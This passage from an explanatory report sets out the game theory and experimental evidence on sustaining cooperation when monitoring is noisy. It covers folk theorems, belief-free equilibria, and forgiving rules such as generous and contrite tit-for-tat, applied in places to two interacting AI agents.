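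A player that cooperates loses an average of 0.25 points a round in fines. A player that defects loses an average of 2.25, and the extra 2 points in fines cancel the 2 it gains by defecting. Because two cooperating players also receive 0.25 a round from each other, they each earn the full 3 on average. False alarms are as frequent as before, and each one still takes 2.5 points from a player that cooperated, but the pair loses nothing. Paying the fine is worthwhile when *w* is at least 5/9, or about 0.56, so players need slightly less patience than they do under shared punishment.

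It would not work with a single alarm. If A had to pay B whenever the shared alarm sounded, A would have reason to cooperate, but B could defect, gain 2 points, and make A more likely to owe it money. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, turned this observation into a general condition. There must be ways of playing in which, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. Under that condition, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Economists call results of this type *folk theorems*. In the standard version of the condition, which Wolitzky calls pairwise full rank, two players with two moves each need at least three signals, but a single alarm has only two, on and off.

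The theorem does not require money. A suspect can compensate the other player by cooperating while the other defects, which lowers the suspect's score for that round from 3 points to 0 and raises the other's from 3 to 5. The pair loses 1 point in total, compared with 4 in a round of mutual defection. Contrite tit-for-tat, described in the next section, has the player who made the error compensate the other in this way. As players become more patient, even this loss shrinks towards zero, because a small change in how they divide the points from many future rounds is enough to deter a defection today.

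The theorem can require extreme patience. If an alarm sounds after 12% of defections and 10% of cooperative acts, the signals still identify the suspect, so the theorem applies. But the fine must then be 2/0.02 = 100 points, and a player would accept it only if *w* were at least 0.98, which means an expected match of about 50 rounds. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) gives an upper bound on how strong players' incentives can be, based on their patience, the precision of the signals and how much payoffs vary along the path of play.

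### When each player has its own evidence

Misreadings like those in Section 1, where A records a defection that B doesn't know about, are cases of *private monitoring*. Each player gets its own signal, so a player that thinks punishment is due may be the only one who thinks so. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the difficulty of these games to the lack of common information.

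A player using grim trigger can do better by ignoring an apparent defection than by punishing it. Suppose that *w* = 0.9, both players use grim trigger, and each independently misreads the other's move with probability ε = 0.05. Both cooperate in round 1, but A reads B's move as a defection. A knows that this reading is wrong, because grim trigger always opens with cooperation, and that B has probably read A's move correctly and will cooperate again. If A punishes, it earns 5 points in the next round and then almost certainly faces defection for the rest of the match. If A ignores what it saw, cooperation will probably continue, and A can expect to earn nearly 7 points more over the rest of the match than if it punishes.

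So A will not punish in round 2. But if A ignores bad signals from round 1, B can defect in round 1 without being punished, and grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium. In Green and Porter's cartel, the firms also know that the alarm is false, but each has a reason to fight because it expects the others to. A has no such reason, since B hasn't seen an alarm. Later in the match, each player would also have to guess what the other has seen, what the other thinks they have seen, and so on, which gets harder with every round.

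*Belief-free equilibria* avoid the guessing. In these, as Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, define them, each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other player has privately observed. This is possible if each player's responses make the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Here is a rule that does this at *w* = 0.9 and ε = 0.05:

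- Start by cooperating.
- While cooperating, if the partner appears to defect, switch to defecting with probability 13%. Otherwise carry on.
- While defecting, if the partner appears to cooperate, switch back with probability 7%. Otherwise carry on.

If a player's partner is cooperating, the player gains 2 points by defecting but makes the partner about 12 percentage points more likely to switch to defection. A switch lowers the player's expected future payoff by about 16.5 points, so the expected loss is 2 points, which cancels the gain. If the partner is defecting, a player that cooperates gets 0 points instead of 1. Cooperating also makes the partner about 6 percentage points more likely to return to cooperation, which raises the player's expected future payoff by 1 point. Because the player breaks even in both cases, it doesn't need to know whether its partner is cooperating or defecting.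 Two players who follow the rule average 2.89 points a round, exactly the value that the formula for shared punishment gives for a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate.

Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that strategies of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimum each player can secure, provided the players are patient and their private signals are accurate. Ely and colleagues found that the prisoner's dilemma is apparently an exception, because in most other games belief-free equilibria cannot support all the payoffs that a folk theorem covers, even as the noise approaches zero.

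These equilibria are also fragile, because an indifferent player loses nothing by never punishing, or by always defecting. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, considers a population that follows such a rule and is joined by a few newcomers who don't. Newcomers who always defect earn 2.89 against followers of the rule above, the same as the followers earn against each other. Against defectors, the newcomers earn 1, while the followers earn less than 1 because they sometimes cooperate. The defectors therefore do better overall, and they spread. Heller shows that in the prisoner's dilemma every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation can unravel in this way.

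The rule also depends on the exact chance of another round. At *w* = 0.99, the 13% would have to be 1.2%. If the match is likelier to continue than the players assumed when they chose their rule, each does best by always cooperating, and so has no reason to punish. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis et al., 2025) requires a strategy to remain optimal for all sufficiently high values of *w*. If private signals are independent given the players' actions, the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that meets this test is defection in every round.

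Some evidence also suggests that people do not play this way. To keep a partner indifferent, a player with less accurate signals has to switch to defection with higher probability, 17% at ε = 0.1 compared with 12% at ε = 0.01. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013) in which subjects did the opposite and retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate.

Better results are possible when players' private signals are almost perfectly correlated. According to work that Heller reviews, any equilibrium of the matching game with public signals then remains an equilibrium, provided players look back only a limited number of rounds. Some of these equilibria are cooperative and also resist newcomers. Each player can be confident that the other has seen the same signal, so a player that punishes expects the other to punish too.

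*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) proves a folk theorem for players who can also exchange non-binding messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, as long as each player's deviations change what others are likely to observe. In earlier constructions of this type, players publicly report what they saw, and punishments depend on the reports. For the reports to be honest, a player's own payoff must not depend on what it reports. A player that collected the fine would accuse its partner every round, so the fines of the previous subsection have to go to a third party or to nobody. If they go to nobody, the fined amount is wasted.

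The two agents in Section 1 could use such an arrangement, but B's claim that it had permission for the extra requests would not help A much, because B would say so whether or not it was true. A would do better to ask the operator before cutting B's access, since the operator issued the permission and gains nothing from either answer.

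## Which forgiving rules end the retaliation, and what does each cost?

An agent that has nobody to ask can still follow a rule that keeps one error from setting off a long exchange of retaliation. Game theorists have proposed several such rules, which are small changes to tit-for-tat. Some tolerate more defection, and others respond to the player's own behaviour as well as its partner's.

These rules can be compared by how many points the pair loses because of an error. Relative to mutual cooperation, the two players together lose 1 point in a round where only one defects and 4 points in a round where both do.

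### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates whenever its partner has just cooperated. After an observed defection, it cooperates with a fixed probability *g* and otherwise defects. Molander showed that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage that even rare errors do to tit-for-tat, without exposing the player to exploitation (*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, 1985).

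The largest safe value of *g* depends on how much a partner could gain by exploiting it. Suppose first that there are no errors and that the match is so long that later rounds count as much as the present one. A player's payoff is *T* = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, *R* = 3 for mutual cooperation, *P* = 1 for mutual defection and *S* = 0 for cooperating with a defector.

A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains *T* − *R* = 2 points at once. In the next round it meets a defection with probability 1 − *g*, which costs it *R* − *S* = 3 points. The single defection does not pay if

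(1 − *g*)(*R* − *S*) ≥ *T* − *R*, which means *g* ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) = 1/3.

A partner that defects in every round earns *T* with probability *g* and *P* otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no better than mutual cooperation if

*gT* + (1 − *g*)*P* ≤ *R*, which means *g* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*) = 1/2.

The player has to deter both kinds of partner, so the largest safe value is the smaller of the two:

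*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)} = 1/3.

The documentation for Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies, gives the same formula in *Overview of past Tournaments*. With the payoffs used here, occasional defection is harder to deter than constant defection. If *T* were 3.5, constant defection would be the slightly harder of the two to deter, and the limit would be 0.8.

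Both simplifying assumptions make the limit too high. If another round follows with probability *w*, the partner discounts future punishment, and *g* cannot exceed 1 − 2/(3*w*). That is 0.26 at *w* = 0.9, 0.17 at *w* = 0.8, and zero at *w* = 2/3, where tit-for-tat itself only just deters a single defection. Errors increase the need for forgiveness but also lower the limit. Players sometimes cooperate when they meant to punish and defect when they meant to cooperate, so defectors and cooperators receive more similar treatment. The safe limit in an endless match falls to 0.325 at ε = 1% and 0.23 at ε = 10%.

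If A slips in round 2, B defects in round 3 with probability 2/3. If B does, A defects in round 4 with probability 2/3, and so on. Counting the slip, the expected number of defections is 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ... = 3, and the pair loses 3 points on average.

The long-run rate of cooperation follows from the same reasoning. Let *c* be the share of moves that are cooperative. The reply to a cooperative move is cooperative with probability 1 − ε, and the reply to a defection is cooperative with probability ε + *g*(1 − 2ε). In the long run the share must reproduce itself:

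*c* = *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(ε + *g*(1 − 2ε)), so *c* = (ε + *g*(1 − 2ε)) / (2ε + *g*(1 − 2ε)).

With *g* = 1/3, two generous players cooperate in 97% of their moves at ε = 1% and in 79% at ε = 10%, earning 2.97 and 2.74 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in 50% of their moves and earn 2.25 points a round at either error rate. However, a *g* of 1/3 is above the safe limit at ε = 10%. With the safe value of 0.23, the generous players would cooperate in 74% of their moves at that error rate.

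A perception error does slightly less harm. If A misreads B's cooperation in round 2, the chain begins with A's reply in round 3, and there are two defections on average instead of three. When the misreading rate ε is 1%, the pair cooperates 98% of the time, and at 10% it cooperates 86% of the time. The rule works for both kinds of error because it ignores who was at fault.

Generous tit-for-tat loses points when its partner really is a defector. Without errors, a constant defector earns 2.33 points a round against it, compared with 1 against tit-for-tat, while the generous player gets 0.67. A partner that defects every other round earns exactly 3, the same as if it had always cooperated, while the generous player's score falls from 3 to 2.17. The partner gains nothing by defecting, but if it defects anyway, it can still considerably lower the generous player's score.

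A little more forgiveness would entirely remove the incentive to cooperate. Boerlijst and colleagues describe *equalizers*, simple rules against which every opponent earns the same long-run average. With the payoffs used here, one of these rules always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after exploiting its partner, cooperates with probability 1/3 after being exploited, and cooperates with probability 2/3 after mutual defection. It differs from generous tit-for-tat only in its probability of cooperating after mutual defection. Every opponent averages 3 against it, including one that never cooperates.

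Generous tit-for-tat also has to forgive at random. If a player forgave every third defection, its partner could predict which defections would go unpunished. Yi and colleagues note that this unpredictability could be a drawback in public policy, where random factors are not popular. For instance, the operator of a shared service might have trouble defending a policy of randomly penalising two in three breaches.

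### Contrite tit-for-tat

A player who has just defected by accident has information that generous tit-for-tat doesn't use, since it knows that its partner's next defection is a reply. Contrite tit-for-tat makes use of this through a record called *standing*. After each round, each player is in good or bad standing, according to these rules:

- A player that cooperated is in good standing.
- A player that defected is in good standing only if, before the round, it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. Its defection then counts as justified punishment.
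- A player that defected in any other circumstances is in bad standing.

A contrite player starts by cooperating, and defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. Boerlijst and colleagues credit the rule to a book that Robert Sugden published in 1986. When A slips, the two players go through the following rounds:

| Round | A plays | B plays | Payoffs | Standing after the round | Reason |
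|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both good | |
| 2 | D (meant C) | C | 5, 0 | A bad, B good | A slips |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | Both good | B punishes, A accepts it |
| 4 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both good | Nothing is left to punish |

The players are cooperating again two rounds after the slip. Each has earned a total of 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6, so they share the loss equally. Over a long match, two contrite players cooperate on a fraction 1/(1 + 2ε) of their moves, which is 98% at ε = 1% and 83% at ε = 10%.

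Defectors do no better against this rule than against tit-for-tat. A constant defector stays in bad standing, so the contrite player punishes it in every round after the first. A partner that defects every other round averages 2.5 points per round against either rule.

In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd (1989) showed that errors can make a rule of this kind evolutionarily stable, meaning that no other rule can spread in a population that uses it. Without errors, no single deterministic rule is stable, because rules that differ only in how they respond to defection behave identically when nobody defects. If mistakes are always possible, every history can occur, so differences between rules affect their payoffs. A rule is then stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Boyd found that a modified tit-for-tat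 meets this condition, and so does unconditional defection.

Tit-for-tat fails the test because, whenever the threat of punishment is large enough to deter a single defection, a player facing another tit-for-tat player does better not to carry it out. Suppose A has defected by mistake and B must decide whether to punish. If B punishes, the two take turns defecting, and B earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If B lets it pass, B earns 3 in every round. Letting it pass is better whenever *w* exceeds 2/3, which is also the condition for tit-for-tat to deter a single defection.

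Contrition solves this problem. B earns 5 by punishing and then returns to 3 a round, so punishing benefits it. A gets 0 for accepting the punishment. If A defected instead, it would get 1 but remain in bad standing and face the same punishment a round later. Accepting is better if *w* is above 1/3.

Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated evolving populations that began as constant defectors, with new rules appearing by mutation. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it were the end result in 79 of 100 runs when the temptation payoff was 5.5 instead of 5, and in 71 when it was 3.5. The only errors were slips, at a rate of one in a thousand moves, so the simulations did not test the rule's main weakness.

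That weakness appears when A misreads a cooperative move by B:

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | B defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 3 | D | C | I punished B, and B accepted it | A defected without cause |
| 4 | C | D | B defected without cause | I punished A, and A accepted it |
| 5 | D | C | I punished B, and B accepted it | A defected without cause |

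Each player believes that its partner repeatedly offends, takes its punishment and offends again, so the two take turns defecting until another error intervenes.

If all errors are misreadings, contrite tit-for-tat is identical to tit-for-tat. A player that always does what it intended is always in good standing by its own record, so it counts every defection it sees as unprovoked and defects in the next round, as a tit-for-tat player would. Two contrite players who misread each other at a constant rate therefore do no better in the long run than two tit-for-tat players.

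Players can avoid this if they share one record of standing. Suppose that both agents in the example from Section 1 consulted the same log and that the grant was missing from it. B would see that it was in bad standing, even if it disagreed, and a contrite B would accept the cut in access without retaliating. The error would disrupt one exchange. With separate logs, B would consider itself in good standing and would not act contritely.

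The record of standing must also be continuous. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that a player cannot work out standing from any fixed number of past moves. If two players have been taking turns defecting, only the one who started is in the wrong, and the first defection may be further back than either remembers. A player needs to store only its own standing and its partner's, but an agent that loses these in a restart cannot recover them from recent history.

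### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. This amounts to cooperating when both players made the same move in the last round, and defecting when they made different moves. The player keeps no account of blame, and the rule recovers from both kinds of error:

| Round | After a slip: A, B | Payoffs | After a misreading: A, B | Payoffs |
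|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | D (meant C), C | 5, 0 | C, C (A records D for B) | 3, 3 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | C, C | 3, 3 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |

After the slip, A has earned 5 and keeps defecting, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. A misreading has the same effect one round later, because A believes it earned 0 and switches to defection.

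Because this recovery includes a round of mutual defection, the pair loses 5 points per error, compared with 3 under generous tit-for-tat and 2 under contrite tit-for-tat. In the example above, the wronged player bears the whole loss, earning 1 point over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6, while the player who made the error still earns 6. The pair cooperates in 97% of moves at ε = 1% and 76% at ε = 10%.

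Constant defectors do well against win-stay, lose-shift. A player using this rule cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, then switches back to cooperation, so it averages half a point per round. The defector averages (*T* + *P*)/2, which is 3 with the payoffs used here, the same as it would get from cooperating. A constant defector earns less than a cooperator only if 2*R* > *T* + *P*.

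With the payoffs used here, defecting against win-stay, lose-shift scores higher than cooperating with it when the future counts for less than the present. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for the rule to be evolutionarily stable as *T* + *wP* < *R* + *wR*. Here that becomes 5 + *w* < 3 + 3*w*, which no *w* below 1 satisfies. If the temptation payoff were 4, the rule would be stable for any *w* above 1/2. The standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs are the borderline case for this rule, so a small change in the game can greatly change its results in simulations.

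The rule also exploits partners who never retaliate. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting until one of them makes another error. Over a long match, it defects about half the time. This hurts the partner but helps the rule in an evolving population, because unconditional cooperators cannot spread and open the way for defectors. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, simulated populations of probabilistic rules that evolved by mutation and selection, and found that win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well.

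Win-stay, lose-shift pairs don't recover from an error if the players move in turn. Each player then cooperates if the last two moves, its own and its partner's, match, and defects if they differ. After A defects by mistake, B defects because the last two moves are C and D, A cooperates because they are D and D, and B defects because they are D and C. The sequence D, D, C repeats until another error, so two of every three moves are defections. In the simulations in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, win-stay, lose-shift pairs scored 106.5, barely more than the 104.5 of tit-for-tat pairs. Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't have this problem. When Boerlijst and colleagues ran their evolutionary simulations with players moving in turn, every run ended in contrite tit-for-tat or a mixture of similar rules.

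Boerlijst and colleagues propose *prudent Pavlov*, a stricter version of win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. A constant defector exploits it in one round out of three instead of one in two, which lowers the defector's average from 3 points a round to 2.33. With the payoffs used here, prudent Pavlov is stable for *w* above about 0.62, and it recovers from both slips and misreadings. Because of the extra round of mutual defection, each error loses the pair 9 points instead of 5, so two prudent players earn about 2.9 points each per round at ε = 1%.

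### Tit-for-two-tats

A player using tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected in two consecutive rounds. This rule is *lenient*, meaning that the player waits for more evidence before punishing. Forgiving rules such as generous tit-for-tat instead leave it to chance whether the player answers a defection.

An isolated slip loses the pair 1 point and provokes no retaliation, and an isolated misreading loses nothing because neither player defects. A player retaliates only if its partner slips, or it misreads its partner, twice in a row, which happens in about one round in 10,000 for each player at ε = 1%. Even then, it usually defects only once, and its partner ignores the defection. Two players using this rule cooperate in 99% of their moves when they slip 1% of the time and in 89% when they slip 10% of the time, more than under any of the other rules.

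The drawback is that tit-for-two-tats doesn't punish a single defection, so a partner can defect in every other round without being punished. That partner earns 5 and 3 alternately, an average of 4, while the tit-for-two-tats player earns 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat would hold the same partner to an average of 3. A constant defector gains less, since it faces permanent defection after two unpunished rounds. Yi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the rule's predictability.

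An agent can deliberately exploit a forgiving rule only if it knows or discovers that its partner is using it, and in some settings it won't. According to Axelrod-Python's documentation, generous tit-for-tat came second by average score in a tournament run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, while tit-for-two-tats came third and win-stay, lose-shift came seventh. Generous tit-for-tat was only 18th by the number of opponents it outscored. A forgiving player rarely beats its partner, but it does well overall because it earns a lot of points with partners willing to cooperate.

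### Why the best rule depends on the other players

Each rule's recovery, as described so far, assumes that both players use it. Different rules can fail to recover together even if each recovers with a copy of itself. Suppose a contrite player, X, meets a win-stay, lose-shift player, Y, and Y slips. Y earns 5 and defects again, while X punishes it. Both earn 1, so Y switches to cooperation, but Y is still in bad standing and X defects. Y earns 0 and switches to defection just as X, satisfied, returns to cooperation. That puts them back where they started:

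| Round | X (contrite) | Y (win-stay, lose-shift) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | D (meant C) | 0, 5 |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 |

The loop continues until another error. For small error rates, the formula of Boerlijst and colleagues gives each player a long-run average payoff of 3/3 + (2/9)(0 + 5 + 1), or about 2.33, which is only slightly more than each of two tit-for-tat players would get.

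A contrite player does better with a tit-for-tat partner, but only when the contrite player is the one who defects by mistake. It then accepts the partner's single defection without retaliating, and both return to cooperation. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player punishes it with one defection and then returns to cooperation. The tit-for-tat player copies that defection because its rule doesn't distinguish deserved punishment from any other defection, and the two take turns defecting.

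Generosity can end the retaliation whichever player made the error. When a generous player with *g* = 1/3 meets a tit-for-tat player, it has a 1/3 chance of ending the exchange each time its turn to retaliate comes. An error by the tit-for-tat player leads to an average of five defections, and an error by the generous player leads to an average of six. Two tit-for-tat players would average 50 defections per error at ε = 1%.

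This helps explain the main finding of Wu and Axelrod, who compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulation, in which rules that score well become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it quickly restored cooperation without the risk of exploitation. Wu and Axelrod judged win-stay, lose-shift not robust. These results concern errors in carrying out a choice, so the ranking favours contrition more than it would if players misread each other.

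*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a computer tournament of the noisy prisoner's dilemma, run to look for rules that do better than tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat performed rather poorly, and the effective rules were generally generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts a similar result from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who showed in 1992 that when errors occur in a population whose rules spread according to their success, generous tit-for-tat eventually prevails over tit-for-tat.

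Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 original entries running again. Without noise, tit-for-tat won 63% of their 25,000 replays. When they flipped each intended move with probability 1%, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat fell from 1st place to 28th. The new winner, which had originally come 47th, cooperated in 61% of its moves, less than the average for the field, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. Rules that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better.

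Bendor and colleagues found that it paid to cooperate more than one's partner, but Knight and colleagues found that it paid to cooperate less, probably mainly because the two tournaments had different entrants. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the people who submitted rules to Axelrod had not been told to expect noise, and that many would otherwise have built in forgiveness or error correction. When many rules keep retaliating after an accident, a cooperative player will often be the target. Knight and colleagues' result is good evidence that tit-for-tat's original victory depended on the absence of errors. It is weaker evidence against generosity, because it ranks only the rules that people happened to submit around 1980.

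One entry did anticipate the problem. Otto Borufsen's rule, which came third in the original tournament, behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra steps for getting out of mutual defection and alternating defections. Every 25 moves it also checks how often its opponent has cooperated, and it turns to defection if the opponent looks random or mostly hostile. Under noise it stayed in the top ten, well ahead of tit-for-tat. The rule combines quick forgiveness of particular defections with a slower judgement of the partner, which none of the four simple rules does. (Rules that go further and estimate whether a given defection was intended are the subject of a later section.)

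According to Bendor's *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993), imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. A player that expects to meet many defectors has to give more weight to being hard to exploit. Boerlijst and colleagues note that generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both do very poorly in a population of defectors, and can thrive only after a stricter rule has made the population more cooperative. Contrite tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors as well as tit-for-tat can.

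A designer who writes the rule for both agents and gives them a shared record can therefore choose contrite tit-for-tat and lose very little to errors or defectors. An agent that meets unfamiliar partners, or that may misread them, is safer with generous tit-for-tat unless most of them are defectors. Tit-for-two-tats suits agents whose partners have no reason to look for weaknesses in it.

The table compares the rules using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two error columns show each player's long-run average payoff per round when both use the rule and ε is 1%. The two exploitation columns show a defecting partner's average payoff per round in a long match without errors. Steady cooperation would earn that partner 3 per round.

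| Rule | Average with slips | Average with misreadings | Constant defector earns | Partner defecting every other round earns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat (*g* = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.33 | 3 | A third of deliberate defections go unpunished |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.5 | Players must agree on who was at fault |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 | 3 | 2.25 | Each error leads to a round of mutual defection, and constant defection pays as well as cooperation |
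| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | 3.00 | 1 | 4 | Isolated defections are free |
| Tit-for-tat, for comparison | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.5 | One error starts a long run of retaliation |

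## What do people do when they sanction each other on unreliable signals?

In laboratory experiments, people who know that errors are possible wait longer before withdrawing cooperation, and this usually earns them more. They show less restraint when they can impose separate penalties on each other, and this can leave a group worse off than if nobody could punish.

### Withdrawing cooperation

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, paid 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. Each match continued after every round with probability 7/8, so its expected length was eight rounds. Subjects played about ten matches, each against a new partner. The computer told players when it had reversed their own move, but showed them only the move their partner actually made. These reversals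 were implementation errors in the sense of Section 1.

Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. The main treatments set ε at 1/8, so at least one player made an error in about one round in four. At the highest ratio, the researchers also ran sessions with ε = 1/16 and with no errors. With ε at 1/8, the only equilibrium at a ratio of 1.5 is for both players to always defect, while the higher ratios also allow cooperative equilibria.

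Fudenberg and colleagues used subjects' moves to estimate how common each of 20 candidate rules was. Some rules came from earlier research and others from what subjects wrote about their own play. For each subject and rule, the researchers calculated how probable the subject's choices in the last four matches would be if the subject followed that rule but sometimes chose the other move by mistake. They then found the mix of rules that made everyone's choices most probable. The model fits the noisy treatments best if subjects depart from their rule in about one choice in ten, in addition to the computer's reversals. When the researchers tested the method on simulated players whose rules they knew, its estimates were close to the true mix, although it can miss rules that fewer than 5% of players use.

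| Benefit/cost ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error rate ε** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% | 82% | 78% |
| Cooperated again after a partner's first defection | 17% or 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% | 77% | 42% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 19% |
| Estimated share of lenient rules | 18% | 62% | 60% | 63% | 82% | 40% |
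| Estimated share of forgiving rules | 31% | 29% | 44% | 57% | 78% | 53% |
| Estimated share of unconditional defectors | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% | 5% | 7% |

(The paper gives two figures for leniency at the lowest ratio, 17% in its text and 29% in a table.)

Errors made people more lenient. The estimated share of lenient strategies was 40% in the treatment without errors and 82% at ε = 1/16. These shares understate the change because unconditional cooperators, who are not waiting for more evidence, make up 24 of the 40 percentage points and none of the 82. Tit-for-two-tats and similar rules became common, while tit-for-tat had a share of 9% or less in the noisy treatments that allow cooperative equilibria. There was no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in the estimates, even at the ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium.

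Many subjects wrote that they had attributed a first defection to error. At the ratio of 4, that was probably wrong more often than not when the defection came in the opening round. At ε = 1/8, 24% of opening moves were defections. If that figure counts the moves subjects chose, Bayes' rule implies that about 69% of observed opening defections were deliberate. The result is also about 69% at ε = 1/16, where both errors and deliberate defections were rarer. Leniency can still make sense at those odds, because one more cooperative move costs 2 units and a round of mutual cooperation is worth 6.

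Lenient players were not always forgiving. At the ratio of 2, 46% of subjects appeared to use versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three consecutive rounds containing a defection and then defect forever. The version that waits for two rounds is an equilibrium at the ratio of 4 if ε is between about 3% and 28%, but not if there are no errors, because a partner could then defect once and lose nothing. When errors are possible, the risk that one in the next round will trigger permanent defection can be enough to deter a partner from defecting. Most matches were short, so the estimates cannot distinguish players who never forgave from players who would have forgiven after more than two rounds of punishment.

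Fudenberg and colleagues also simulated each rule against the estimated mix of rules. At the ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 units a match, tit-for-tat 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Tit-for-tat earned nearly as much as tit-for-two-tats because few partners retaliated when it misfired, and because eight rounds leave little time for retaliation to spiral. At the ratio of 1.5, constant defection did best. In the experiment itself, subjects classified as constant defectors earned more than others at the ratio of 1.5, about the same at 2, and less at 2.5 and 4.

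Subjects could have exploited each other's leniency, as Section 4 showed for tit-for-two-tats, but they rarely did. Some rules that defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards would have earned slightly more than any rule that people used (0.2% more at the ratio of 4). Subjects may not have had time to discover this in ten or so matches. Not all subjects learned to cooperate, either. At the ratio of 4, 16% defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they had little chance to find out what cooperation would have earned them.

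Leniency does not seem to come from generosity. After the main game, subjects divided money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient than the rest. FORRT's entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists a replication project by Camerer and colleagues (2016) that counts as successful, meaning that it found a significant effect in the same direction. That criterion can confirm a difference between treatments but not a whole mix of strategies.

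### Penalties under private signals

In these matches, players can sanction each other only by withdrawing cooperation. Economists usually study separate penalties in a *public goods game*, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) had groups of four play for ten periods. Each player received 20 tokens per period, and every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Each contributed token therefore returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor.

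Players then saw a figure for each other member's contribution. Depending on the treatment, the figure was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise the computer drew a random number from the other possible contributions. It made a separate draw for each observer, so the evidence was private, as in the misreadings of Section 1. At 90% accuracy, at least one of the three others saw a figure below the full amount for a player who had contributed everything in 27% of periods. At 50% accuracy, this happened in 88% of periods. Each token a player spent on a penalty took 3 from its target.

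| Accuracy of signals | Chances to punish that players took | Tokens spent per penalty | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of possible gains achieved, periods 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 16.8 | 69% |
| 90% | 17.5% | 2.07 | 16.4 | 44% |
| 50% | 25.2% | 1.84 | 11.3 | 8% |
| 50%, no penalties possible | – | – | 8.8 | 34% |

Players punished about twice as often when signals were 50% accurate as when they were 100% accurate, although each penalty was slightly smaller. The researchers had expected them to punish less when the evidence was worse. Noise made more players look like free-riders, which accounts for much of the increase. Players did discount the noisy signals, but they kept punishing, only less selectively. At 50% accuracy, the size of a penalty depended only about a third as much on how far the target's contribution seemed to fall below the punisher's own.

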